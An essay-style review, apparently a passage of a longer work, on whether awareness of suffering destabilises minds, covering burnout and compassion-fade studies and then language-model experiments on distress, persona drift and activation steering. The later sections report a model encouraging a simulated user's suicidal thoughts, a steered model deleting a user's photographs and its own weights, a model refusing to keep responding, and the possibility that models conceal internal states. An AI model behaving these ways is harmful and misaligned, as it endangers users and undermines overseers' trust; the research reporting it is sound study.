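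These correlations partly reflect how the questionnaires measure burnout. Depersonalisation, an unfeeling attitude to patients, counts as part of burnout but is also close to a lack of empathy. ProQOL's burnout scale includes an item on being "a very caring person", and agreeing with it lowers the burnout score. Eight of the 29 studies of nurses used ProQOL. Emotional exhaustion is a fairer test, because someone can be exhausted and still care a great deal. In Cairns and colleagues' review, students with more cognitive empathy were only slightly less exhausted (−0.10), and affective empathy had no significant connection with exhaustion.

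Cognitive empathy had its strongest link with a sense of accomplishment (0.21). Perhaps students who understand their patients get better results and feel good about it. Confident students may also rate themselves highly on everything, including empathy.

Nurses who were better at taking other people's perspectives were less burnt out (correlation −0.21), and those who scored higher on personal distress were more burnt out (0.30). Empathic concern, another component of empathy, was not significantly related to burnout. The pattern was similar in surveys of depression, and the doubts about how questionnaires measure personal distress apply here too. Even if the 0.30 correlation is accurate, personal distress accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in burnout (0.30² = 0.09).

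None of this tests Cost directly. Cost is about sharing suffering, but reviews often count empathic concern as affective empathy, and people can feel concern without sharing the suffering. A scale of emotional empathy used in several of Wilkinson and colleagues' studies comes closer to measuring sharing, but its results conflict. Among 124 American emergency nurses and doctors, those who scored higher tended to be more exhausted (a correlation of 0.40). Among 178 Korean hospital nurses, there was practically no correlation (−0.03). The emergency staff may have had less time to recover between one patient's distress and the next, or the American result may be due to chance.

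There is also the question of which comes first. Empathy might exhaust people or protect them, but exhaustion might also make them less empathic. All ten of Wilkinson and colleagues' studies questioned people only once, as did 28 of the 29 studies of nurses, so they can't separate these possibilities. A study that measured empathy (*E*) and burnout (*B*) twice, a year apart, could fit two equations:

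*B*₂ = *a* + *bB*₁ + *cE*₁

*E*₂ = *f* + *gE*₁ + *hB*₁

If empathy wears people out, *c* should be positive, because more empathic people should become more burnt out than their earlier burnout would predict. If empathy protects them, *c* should be negative. If burnout erodes empathy, *h* should be negative. A one-off survey can't separate these last two effects, because both produce a negative correlation between empathy and burnout.

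Burnt-out staff who lose their empathy are withdrawing, and their numbness may hide the damage done earlier by sharing others' suffering. A nurse might start out sharing much of her patients' distress, burn out after three years and stop feeling much for anybody. If researchers surveyed her only in her fourth year, she would count as evidence that *unempathic* people burn out.

Even studies that follow people over time can be hard to interpret. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months while they took part in a programme to protect their psychological health, which makes it difficult to tell what effect the exposure alone would have had.

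### People who find the work good for them

Many people who work with suffering say they find it rewarding. Of the American nurses who took ProQOL, 44.1 per cent had high compassion satisfaction, compared with 15.1 per cent of the Chinese nurses. Among the 323 nurses at the large hospital, 29 per cent had high satisfaction and none had low.

Nurses can find their work satisfying and still be troubled by it, for example by having bad dreams. In that hospital, satisfaction was strongly related to lower burnout (−0.77) but only weakly to lower secondary traumatic stress (−0.39). Squaring these correlations shows that satisfaction shares about 60 per cent of its variation with burnout and about 15 per cent with secondary traumatic stress. Some of the stronger relationship is built in, because ProQOL's burnout scale gives lower scores to people who say they are happy. *Factors affecting nurses'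 professional quality of life in Europe*, a review of 35 studies with 10,853 participants, likewise found moderate satisfaction alongside moderate burnout and secondary traumatic stress in most of the studies.

Some trauma therapists go further and say that watching clients recover has made them stronger or more hopeful, which researchers call vicarious resilience. There is no reason to doubt them, but they are describing clients they helped who got better. A therapist whose clients mostly got worse would have less to be hopeful about. Compassion satisfaction, by definition, also depends on being able to help. A mind aware of all suffering could take comfort in the recoveries it knew about, but it would also know about everyone who suffered and never saw a therapist.

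These reports count against the idea that close contact with suffering only drains people. Some people also gain something from it, so their capacity to regulate strain may grow along with the strain they bear. It would then be harder to establish that this capacity has a limit, even in human beings.

### What happens after the shift ends

Each of these jobs resembles full awareness in some respects and falls far short of it in others. A moderator may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. At 10 seconds each, a moderator could review 2,880 items in an eight-hour shift, far more cases than a hospice nurse meets in a year, but could not learn much about any victim. No job involves knowing thousands of sufferers as well as the nurse knows her few patients.

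All of them also go home, and this may make a bigger difference than it seems. Suppose each working day adds 10 units of strain, and that each night removes a fraction *r* of whatever strain has built up. From one morning to the next, strain then follows the rule

*S*(next) = (1 − *r*) × (*S* + 10)

and it levels off at 10 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. If a night's rest removes half the strain, the worker wakes up with about 10 units every morning, however many years she stays. If it removes a tenth, she ends up at 90. If nothing is ever removed, the strain rises by 10 a day for good, reaching 3,650 after a year. A group of workers who had been stable for decades could therefore tell us very little about a mind with no nights off.

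This is only a model, and it assumes that recovery needs a break. People might also recover while the exposure continues, by getting used to it. Moderators in some studies describe becoming desensitised and detached, which may help them keep functioning but make them less aware of the suffering. Recovery matters for Limit only if it reduces the strain without reducing awareness.

Surveys of paid staff also leave out people who avoided such work from the start, and they include few questions about drastic changes in goals. The closest question is whether staff are thinking of leaving, but a nurse who wants a different job has not usually changed her mind about what matters. So this research provides evidence about breakdown and withdrawal, but almost none about goal change.

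Many relatives who look after someone at home have no shifts and can't resign, which makes them a useful comparison with professionals. Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of unpaid carers of older people, which found no significant link between empathic concern and burnout, anxiety or depression. Concern apparently did not become harmful, even with constant exposure to one person's decline. A carer at home knows that person better than any professional could, but she isn't expected to know even one other person as well, let alone everyone.

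## Whether people turn away from mass suffering because they cannot bear it

A woman who looks after her dying father may grieve for him for months, then feel almost nothing when she hears on the radio that ten thousand people have died in a famine. Psychologists call this insensitivity to large numbers "psychic numbing". A related term, "compassion fade", refers to a fall in concern or giving per victim as the number of victims rises.

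People may go numb to mass suffering because they would otherwise be overwhelmed, as Eliot's narrator suspects when she says that dullness protects us. If so, their numbness gives some support to the view that full awareness would break any mind. It gives much less support if people are bad at imagining a famine, or if they turn away to save money or effort.

### Feelings that do not multiply

Slovic (2007) argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that people ignore genocide partly because numbers don't move them. In his account, attention and mental images produce the feelings that motivate people to help, but a death toll gives them nothing to picture. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

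Slovic thinks our feelings evolved to protect us and those close to us from immediate, visible dangers, so they respond poorly to distant slaughter. He also suggests that each additional victim affects us less as the number grows, just as a second candle noticeably brightens a dark room but a hundredth hardly does.

If this is right, people who feel little about a genocide are not shielding themselves, because the unbearable feeling never arises. Some of the neglect may not be psychological, since viewers can't turn away from something they have barely seen. Slovic reports that in all of 2004, the nightly news gave the genocide in Darfur 18 minutes on ABC, five on NBC and three on CBS. But he also quotes the journalist Samantha Power, who wrote that bystanders to genocide could retreat to a "twilight between knowing and not knowing", which sounds more like avoidance.

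### One child or two

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether compassion starts to decline with as few as two victims. They showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. When asked how much they would give, the students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for both.

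The gap was much smaller with real money. Another 168 students had just earned 70 kronor and could put any of it in an envelope for charity. They gave 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. The researchers count this difference as significant, but the p-value is about 0.10 on an ordinary two-sided test.

In a further experiment, 107 students saw one, two or eight children at a time and gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor respectively. Activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling fell as the number of children rose, while activity in a frowning muscle did not change significantly.

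Concern per victim can fall whether total concern rises, stays level or falls. Suppose that one victim attracts 24 kronor and that *n* victims together attract

24 × *n*^*k*.

The exponent *k* shows how the total responds to the number of victims. For four victims:

| *k* | Total | Per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 12 |
| 0 | 24 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 3 |

If every victim counts equally, *k* is 1. In the other three rows, concern per victim falls, while total concern doubles, stays level and halves, respectively.

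Västfjäll and colleagues' results with one and eight children are closest to the case where total giving stays level, with a *k* of about −0.08. A single child received 24.9 kronor, while each of the eight received about 2.7. If the total had stayed level, each of the eight would have received 3.1, so nearly all of the fall per child comes from students giving roughly the same sum however many children they saw. A student who had decided to spend about 20 kronor on charity that day would give this way without being numb.

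Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that people can't bear the suffering of many. They asked 131 students for hypothetical donations and varied how they presented the children. Students offered 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children in separate photographs, and 32.1 when the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family. If eight hungry children were too much to bear, presenting them as a family shouldn't have raised donations. Students also reported more negative feeling about helping the family (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5) than about helping the unrelated children (2.4), yet they offered the family more. This fits Slovic's account, since one family is easier to picture than eight strangers. However, each version had only about 26 students.

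Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that giving falls because people lose positive feelings, not because they are escaping negative ones. But they asked students how they felt about *helping*, and a smile may reflect the pleasure of giving more than concern for a hungry child. We can therefore learn little from their results about how much participants shared the children's suffering.

### Damping a feeling in advance

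*Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) proposes that the suffering of large groups could move people strongly, but that people dampen their feelings beforehand because they expect them to be a burden. If so, compassion should depend on whether there is a burden to avoid.

They tested this by showing 120 American students pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur, with names and ages. Half expected only to rate their feelings, while the other half also expected to say how much money they would donate. In an earlier survey, students had rated helping eight children as more expensive than helping one (4.47 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale).

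Students who did not expect a request for money felt more compassion for eight children than for one, though the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Those who expected a request felt slightly less for eight, but this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.28). Expecting a request lowered compassion for eight children (p = 0.01), the clearest of these effects, but made no detectable difference to compassion for one. The students did not seem to feel more distant from the larger group or to think helping it was more futile.

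People apparently can feel more for eight children than for one when they don't expect to have to give money, which counts against the idea that people can't feel more for larger numbers. But the cost Cameron and Payne varied was financial, and a student who feels less for eight children because she expects to pay more is trying to save money rather than protect her sanity. One of the nine questions on the compassion scale asked whether it was appropriate to give money, so part of the drop in scores may have been reluctance to pay rather than a loss of feeling.

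In their second experiment, sixty students, all expecting a request for money, saw one, four or eight children and moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. Students who were good at regulating their emotions were less upset when there were more children. Among those who were bad at it, the number of children made no significant difference.

Cameron and Payne take this to mean that numbness requires skill. Students who were poor at regulating their emotions were not much more upset by eight children than by one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that numbness protects us from being overwhelmed, because these students had the least protection and should have reacted much more strongly to the eight.

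In the third experiment, 112 students were told either to stay detached or to let themselves feel whatever came. Among those told to stay detached, distress rose over the minute when they saw one child but stayed flat when they saw eight. Among those told to let themselves feel, it rose at about the same rate in both cases. This suggests that regulating emotions can produce compassion fade. But the evidence is less direct than it sounds, because students who saw eight children were not significantly less upset if they had been told to stay detached (p = 0.32).

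Both accounts may be partly right, as *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also suggests. Emotion regulation could explain why people sometimes feel less as the number of victims rises, and weak imagination could explain why they often don't feel more even when they let themselves feel.

### Choosing not to empathise

People also avoid sharing the feelings of one stranger at a time. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, with no requirement to donate anything. Each deck led to a photograph of a person, who in the first experiments was a child refugee. Participants were told to feel what the child felt and write a sentence about it if they chose one deck, and to write a sentence about the child's age and gender if they chose the other.

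Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck about 36 per cent of the time. They may have avoided it because describing feelings is harder than guessing an age, so in one study people had to give three words for the person's emotion whichever deck they chose, and only with the empathy deck did they also have to share that emotion. They still chose the empathy deck only 41 per cent of the time.

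The pain of sharing a refugee's feelings does not seem to explain why people avoided empathy, since they avoided it about as much when the faces were happy. In the last study, people chose between empathising with a refugee child for three seconds and for ten. They chose ten seconds 38 per cent of the time, and those who felt more upset by the photographs were no less likely to do so (a correlation of 0.03).

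How good people thought they were at empathy mattered more. In two studies, researchers gave people made-up feedback on a few practice rounds. Those told they were better at empathy than 95 per cent of others then chose it 48 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 33 per cent for those told they were average. If people avoided empathy because they feared being overwhelmed, it would be strange for praise to make them choose it more often, since someone who is better at feeling others' pain presumably has more of it to dread.

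Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it is mentally taxing, but their participants would have given up only a modest sum to avoid it. The average participant would have accepted $1.61 to do the other task instead of a hypothetical $2 to empathise, a difference of 39 cents each time.

Photographs of strangers with no story attached are an odd test of empathy. In an additional study that used short texts describing people's experiences, participants preferred to empathise. More detail made empathy more attractive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were mainly afraid of knowing too much.

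Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* describes follow-up work in which some of the same researchers found that compassion can also be taxing and that people may be unwilling to feel it. This counts against Ricard's claim that people never tire of compassion, though most of us have had much less practice at it than he has.

### How reliable are the findings?

Much of this research grew out of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more readily than an unidentified or statistical one. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, reported that people cared more once the victim had been determined, even if they learned nothing else about her. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, asked people to contribute to treatment for one sick child or for a group of eight. People contributed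 far more for the single child, although the total cost of treatment was the same.

Recent attempts to repeat such results have gone badly. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated a well-known experiment from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, and found no effect. Their estimate of the share of variation in giving that identification explains was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.3 per cent. Even the top of that range corresponds to a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups:

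2 × √(0.003 ÷ 0.997) ≈ 0.11

Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. People were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

Slovic's account leads us to expect that a name and a face are what move people, and these failures weaken that claim. They are weaker evidence against compassion fade, which can be tested without unidentified victims. Västfjäll and colleagues, for example, compared one named child with eight named children.

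*Helping one or helping many* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) describes demonstrations of compassion fade as common. It uses a meta-analysis to reconcile the competing explanations, in a framework that distinguishes people's concern for themselves from their concern for others. Pooling many studies reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't help if researchers mostly published experiments that found the effect. The failed replications make that worry more serious.

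Outside the laboratory, donations may instead rise with the number of victims. *Compassion for all*, a working paper from the University of Basel, found that online fundraising projects raised more money when they seemed to help a larger group. This doesn't show that any one donor felt more compassion, because a project for a whole village may attract more donors.

### What turning away would prove

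If compassion fade is real and people dampen their feelings on purpose, this would show that they expect awareness of mass suffering to burden them in some way, perhaps with expense, effort or pain. It would not show that the awareness would destabilise them, because people often avoid things they could withstand, such as swimming in a cold sea.

The trouble is that we would expect people to turn away in either case. Say there is a 90 per cent chance that they would do so if mass suffering would break them, and an 80 per cent chance if it would only be unpleasant, tiring or expensive. (The figures are invented, but it is hard to see why they should be far apart.) Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities and then learned that people turn away should put the chance that it would break them at

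0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent,

which is hardly any change.

People may also overestimate how much mass suffering will upset them. Cameron and Payne cite research by Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James in which people predicted that they would feel worse as a death toll rose, but their actual feelings didn't keep pace with the number. Someone who avoids the news for fear of being overwhelmed might therefore not have been overwhelmed by it.

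Evidence about what happens to people who don't turn away would be more useful. In these experiments, the students who let themselves feel whatever came are the closest to such people, and they were no more upset by eight children than by one. But they looked at photographs for a minute, and they may have imagined very little of what was happening in Darfur. Detachment in burnt-out nurses is a better candidate for protective numbness, because it can follow years of contact with suffering.

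## What language models do when they meet suffering

Language models are programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing, and developers usually train them further to act as helpful assistants. A model processes every word a user gives it, whereas people can turn away from the news. Researchers can give a model a traumatic story, question it afterwards, and record its internal activity throughout. They can also amplify parts of that activity more precisely than anyone can in a person.

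A model's behaviour may change because it has read about someone else's suffering, or because the user has rejected or insulted it. Only the first bears directly on the effects of being aware of others' suffering. Experiments on both measure what models write, what they choose and which patterns appear in their internal activity. All of these could occur in a system with no experiences, so none of the experiments shows that a model feels anything.

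### Anxious answers

Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's anxiety. They repeated it after the model had read traumatic narratives, and again after it had read relaxation texts. GPT-4's anxiety score rose after the narratives and fell after the relaxation texts, but remained above its starting level.

Text prediction could explain these answers. In human writing, frightened remarks follow a frightening story more often than calm ones do, so a program that predicts text will tend to give frightened answers after one. If a person gave the same answers, we would conclude that the stories had upset her, but an actor could fill in the same form as Hamlet without being anxious. To find out whether anything besides the text affected GPT-4's answers, researchers would have to change its internal state and leave the text alone.

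### Tracking a feeling without repeating it

A model can register a user's emotion and express a different one in its reply. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, short descriptions of situations that people had labelled with one of ten emotions. A simple classifier given only the model's internal activity picked the right emotion for 63.6 per cent of new descriptions, against 10 per cent by chance. But a classifier given only the words got 54.6 per cent, so most of this success doesn't require much understanding.

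The model then wrote brief replies to 200 messages in the role of a medical assistant. Of these replies, 77 per cent matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's message did. The drop was largest for furious users, while replies to grateful users sounded even more grateful than the users. We would expect much the same from a good nurse, who stays calm when a patient is furious. Bollepally and colleagues call producing a suitable response "affective empathy", but the model could do all this by working out what the user feels and replying politely, which is closer to cognitive empathy.

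### Drifting out of character

Longer conversations with distressed people can go badly wrong. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and also answer questions as their usual selves. They then subtracted each model's average internal activity when playing characters from its average when answering as the usual assistant. The result was a direction, a pattern in the model's activity that tracks a concept, in this case how far the model is behaving as the assistant its developers trained it to be.

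Lu and colleagues then had other AI models pose as users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. All three models stayed in character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from that character when the user was working through emotional troubles, a change the researchers call persona drift. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, drifted so far while talking with a simulated user in distress that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

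Contact with suffering appears to have destabilised the model, but conversations about whether AI systems are self-aware caused similar drift, and so did requests to write in a particular voice. Perhaps anything that takes a model away from businesslike tasks makes it less likely to stay in character as the assistant.

Strain also didn't obviously build up. The content of a user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message. A nurse at the end of a dreadful week would not recover because somebody asked her about a spreadsheet, but a drifting model might. (The messages themselves depend on what came before, so the conversation's history still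 matters indirectly.)

Drift makes harmful replies more likely, but not inevitable. In one of the three models, the less assistant-like a first reply was, the more often the model went on to answer a harmful question. The character a model drifts into also matters, because a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant. A model that plays a despairing user's fellow sufferer could do a lot of damage while remaining fluent and attentive, so it would not have broken down or withdrawn. This is closest to goal change, since the model no longer does what the assistant is supposed to do, but it has not set out to end all suffering.

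Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by setting a minimum for how assistant-like the model's activity could be. If *p* is the model's position along the direction and *t* is the minimum, the method replaces *p* with

max(*p*, *t*)

With *t* at 5, a position of 2 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7. The rest of the activity in that layer is unchanged. This method curbed the harmful replies to the distressed user. In a larger test on models prompted to play villains, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' combined score on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence.

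A model can apparently become steadier without getting worse at reading emotions, at least on test questions. But the 60 per cent figure comes from villains rather than sufferers, and the evidence about the distressed user is a single case.

### Being told to try again

Models can also appear to break down when nobody is suffering. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Another AI model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A reply might score 1 or 2 if the model apologised for repeated mistakes, and 6 if it called its own performance abysmal. A score of 9 or 10 meant an incoherent collapse.

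Over eight turns, the average negative-emotion score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with under 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. At its worst, Gemma wrote in capitals that it was breaking down, and its sentences became ungrammatical. Gemini 2.5 Flash grovelled but stayed coherent, and in one case refused to respond to any more messages that just said "Wrong", which resembles withdrawal. Claude, Anthropic's model, expressed nothing stronger than an occasional "ugh".

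These differences seem to come from training. Soligo and colleagues compared the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families before and after their developers trained them as assistants. Before this training, all three expressed distress at broadly similar rates. The training made Gemma more likely to express it and the other two less likely. When continuing a reply that opened neutrally, Gemma expressed high frustration in 2 per cent of its continuations before assistant training and 6 per cent after. The trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

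Systems that started out alike and faced the same pressure panicked or stayed calm because of how people had trained them, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from one mind to another. But this doesn't show that training can increase how much strain a mind can regulate, because the calm models may have had less strain to regulate.

The researchers also tried to make Gemma calmer. Telling it that it was naturally calm and that unsolved puzzles were fine lowered its average score from 4.3 to 2, but about one reply in ten still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not help. Training it to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs, each with one calm and one frustrated reply to the same puzzle, cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The improvement carried over to questions that didn't involve numbers.

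It is hard to show in experiments on compassion training that people who become calmer remain as aware of suffering as before. Gemma did no worse on a test of emotional understanding after becoming calmer, but passing such a test requires much less than grasping how bad someone's suffering is.

The retraining was better at preventing spirals than at stopping them once they had started. When the researchers gave the retrained model the start of an extremely distressed reply to continue, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

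Soligo and colleagues found that retraining Gemma reduced signs of negative emotion in its internal activity as well as in its words, which suggests that the model had not just learned to hide its distress. Where the retraining worked also points this way. A model processes text through a stack of layers in sequence. Adjusting only layers 30 to 35, in the middle of the network, worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them, whereas adjusting only the layers from 40 onwards did little. If the training had only changed the wording, changes near the output should have been enough. The researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to conceal such states.

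Developers have also begun to look for distress in their models. According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (a safety and behaviour report) for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 2026, describes signs of distress in the model's words and internal activity when its reasoning was in conflict. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions that the model used an emoticon of someone flipping a table when frustrated. Both examples concern a model's own difficulties rather than its response to others' suffering.

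### Whose pain registers?

To compare a model's response to its own troubles with its response to a user's, researchers need to measure both in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, found that models represent emotion concepts as directions in their internal activity. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 models. They averaged each model's activity over sentences that describe pain, including grief and humiliation, and subtracted its average over sentences about other things, such as fear, anger and a harmless sensation on the skin. The model's activity on a new text can then be scored along this direction, much as a weighted sum of voxels is used to detect felt pain in a brain scan.

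They then gave the models 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted or threatened the model or kept rejecting its work; in others, the user was grieving, ill, abused or in crisis; the rest were neutral. The researchers took their measurements just before the model replied. The figures below are in standard deviations from each model's average over all the conversations.

| Direction | Harm to the model | User's suffering | Neutral |
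|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

In all 25 models, pain was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. Fear, negative emotion and sadness were higher on average for the user's suffering.

It may seem from the −0.60 that users' suffering makes the pain direction fall, but most of that comes from one kind of suffering. There were five kinds, with 20 conversations each, and physical pain scored −1.43. The other four therefore averaged

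(5 × −0.60 + 1.43) ÷ 4 ≈ −0.39,

which is close to the −0.35 for neutral conversations. A user's grief or abuse leaves the pain direction roughly where small talk leaves it, and a user's kidney stone lowers it. The direction seems to have little to do with bodies. When the researchers amplified it, models wrote about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and hardly ever about physical sensations.

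One problem with this comparison is that the harm to the model was mostly hostility, while the users were suffering from things like illness and bereavement. A direction that mainly tracks humiliation would respond more to hostility, whoever the victim was. Tagliabue and colleagues checked this by rewriting 60 of the hostile conversations so that users insulted themselves ("You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot"). The pain direction then rose only about half as far above the neutral level, so the target matters but doesn't account for the whole rise.

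It is also unclear whether the direction tracks harm to *the model* or to whoever is about to speak. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant did the insulting and the user was about to answer, the gap between harm and suffering was nearly as large as before (0.98 against 1.07). It also made little difference whether the model was playing itself, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. If the conversation was dialogue in a book the user was writing, the gap shrank to about a fifth. A novelist who keeps track of how each character has been treated, to work out what that character will say next, might show the same pattern. The researchers say that their tests don't settle whose pain the direction represents.

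### The answer changes from layer to layer

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) gave three of the models the same 20 insults and threats as remarks to the assistant, as something the user was about to say to a coworker, and as something the user's partner had said to the user. Ferrara measured how far each raised activation along the pain direction above its level for neutral requests framed the same way, and rebuilt the direction at every layer.

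Harm to the assistant clearly raised activation along the direction the most in only 3 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 15 of 64 in Qwen 2.5 32B. These were all early or middle layers. In most layers from the middle onwards, including the last layer of all three models, harm to the coworker or the user raised it more. At the middle layers that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, harm to the assistant had the largest effect in one model and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two.

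The two sets of results can both be right. A humiliated coworker and a user with a kidney stone are both suffering, but a direction that mainly tracks humiliation would respond only to the coworker. Other people's troubles may also register strongly in late layers because those layers are closest to the output and the model is about to write about those troubles. Ferrara used only 20 sentences and one framing for each target, so some of the ordering could come from the wording of the frames.

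Ferrara also compared matched sentences about the speaker's own pain and someone else's. Sentences about someone else's pain shifted the model's activations along the direction about half as far as sentences about the speaker's pain.

### What would count as sharing?

De Vignemont and Singer's first condition for empathy is that the observer is in an emotional state, and none of these measurements can establish that a model is in one. But we can ask whether a model shares a user's suffering in a weaker sense that doesn't require feeling. It does if reading about the suffering produces the same internal pattern as harm to the model itself, and the model still represents the suffering as the user's.

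According to Tagliabue and colleagues' measurements, models don't share pain in this sense. They might share something less specific, since negative emotion was about as high in response to a user's suffering as in response to harm to the model, and far higher than in neutral conversations. Human empathy for pain may be similarly unspecific.

The method also makes sharing hard to find on the pain direction, because the researchers built that direction by subtracting sentences about fear and negative emotion. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, its similarity to the direction for negative emotion was 0.21. When they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences only, the similarity rose to 0.77. They had a good reason to subtract, which was to isolate pain, but they may have removed the part of pain that a model shares.

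Ferrara's measurements differ by layer. One layer may respond more to harm to the assistant and a later one more to harm to a coworker, so there may be no single answer to whether the model as a whole shares the coworker's pain.

Even if the same pattern appears in both cases, a direction that rises when the user is afraid may just record the user's fear, as a temperature chart records a fever without being hot. To show more than that, researchers would have to find that the rise affects the model's own behaviour in the same way as it does when someone threatens the model. These experiments don't include that test.

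Evidence from models therefore doesn't settle whether a mind must share suffering to grasp it. A model may respond sensibly to a grieving user while activity along its pain direction stays at the level seen in small talk. Someone who denies Sharing can cite this as a grasp of suffering without sharing it, but someone who accepts Sharing will reply that the model doesn't grasp how bad grief is.

### Amplifying pain

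Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the pain direction affects what models do. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B some extra training so that it would stop answering every question about its state by denying that it has feelings. Then they had it choose between two buttons, one of which permanently deleted the user's poems and photographs of their children. The table shows what percentage of the time the model chose that button while the researchers amplified various directions.

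| The other button | Nothing amplified | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Turns on a desk lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Deletes the user's spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |

With pain amplified, the model also chose 88 per cent of the time to delete its own weights (the numbers that define it) rather than turn on the lamp. Ferrara repeated the choice between the photographs and the lamp and got close to the original results, with 83 per cent under pain and 16 per cent under sadness.

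The model seems to have lost its ability to weigh consequences rather than acquired a destructive goal. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Escape from pain doesn't explain its behaviour either, because it pressed a button that promised relief with no drawback only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when nothing was amplified. Its answers to factual questions were as accurate as usual, so the damage was not general.

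We can't learn much from this about awareness of others' suffering, because a user's suffering hardly raises the pain direction, though it does raise fear and sadness. Amplifying fear rarely led to a harmful choice, while amplifying sadness often did in two of the three cases. The amplification was also far from natural, and at half the strength, most choices hardly changed. In 140 conversations without amplification, in which users insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model, it never chose the harmful button.

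A result from Berg and Kaiser (2026), cited by Tagliabue and colleagues, may be more relevant. When Berg and Kaiser amplified a direction for negative feeling in general, models used a tool to remove it and avoided options that came with it. A user's suffering seems to activate something like this direction. If a model behaved the same way when a user's grief caused its negative state, it would resemble a person in personal distress. Nobody has yet shown that a user's grief is enough to cause this behaviour.

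### Asking the model

The obvious way to tell whether a model is in such a state is to ask it, as Ben-Zion and colleagues did. Ferrara tested whether asking works by amplifying directions for pain, sadness and fear while models carried out ordinary tasks. The models then had to say whether anything had changed, and to choose from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.

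Amplified pain makes a model's writing gloomy, so the model might give the right answer just by rereading what it had written. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same text with the amplification removed. In 106 of the 108 combinations of smaller model, emotion, strength and wording, whenever the model named the emotion with the amplification, it also named it from the text alone. Qwen 2.5 32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

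Even so, a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness at least 98 per cent of the time using the models' internal activity just before they answered. After training on examples, the models reported the right state every time on new tasks, even though the text gave no clue. But when Ferrara trained two models to report some states and tested them on others, they almost never named the new states correctly in the format they had practised, and often reported sadness as pain.

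When Ferrara left the amplification on while the models answered, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, they named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. This suggests that the models' earlier failure wasn't due to the amplification being off by the time they answered. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of its reports about itself, but it also did so in 38.3 per cent of its judgements of an emotionally neutral passage supposedly written by someone else, so the first figure doesn't show that it was noticing its own pain.

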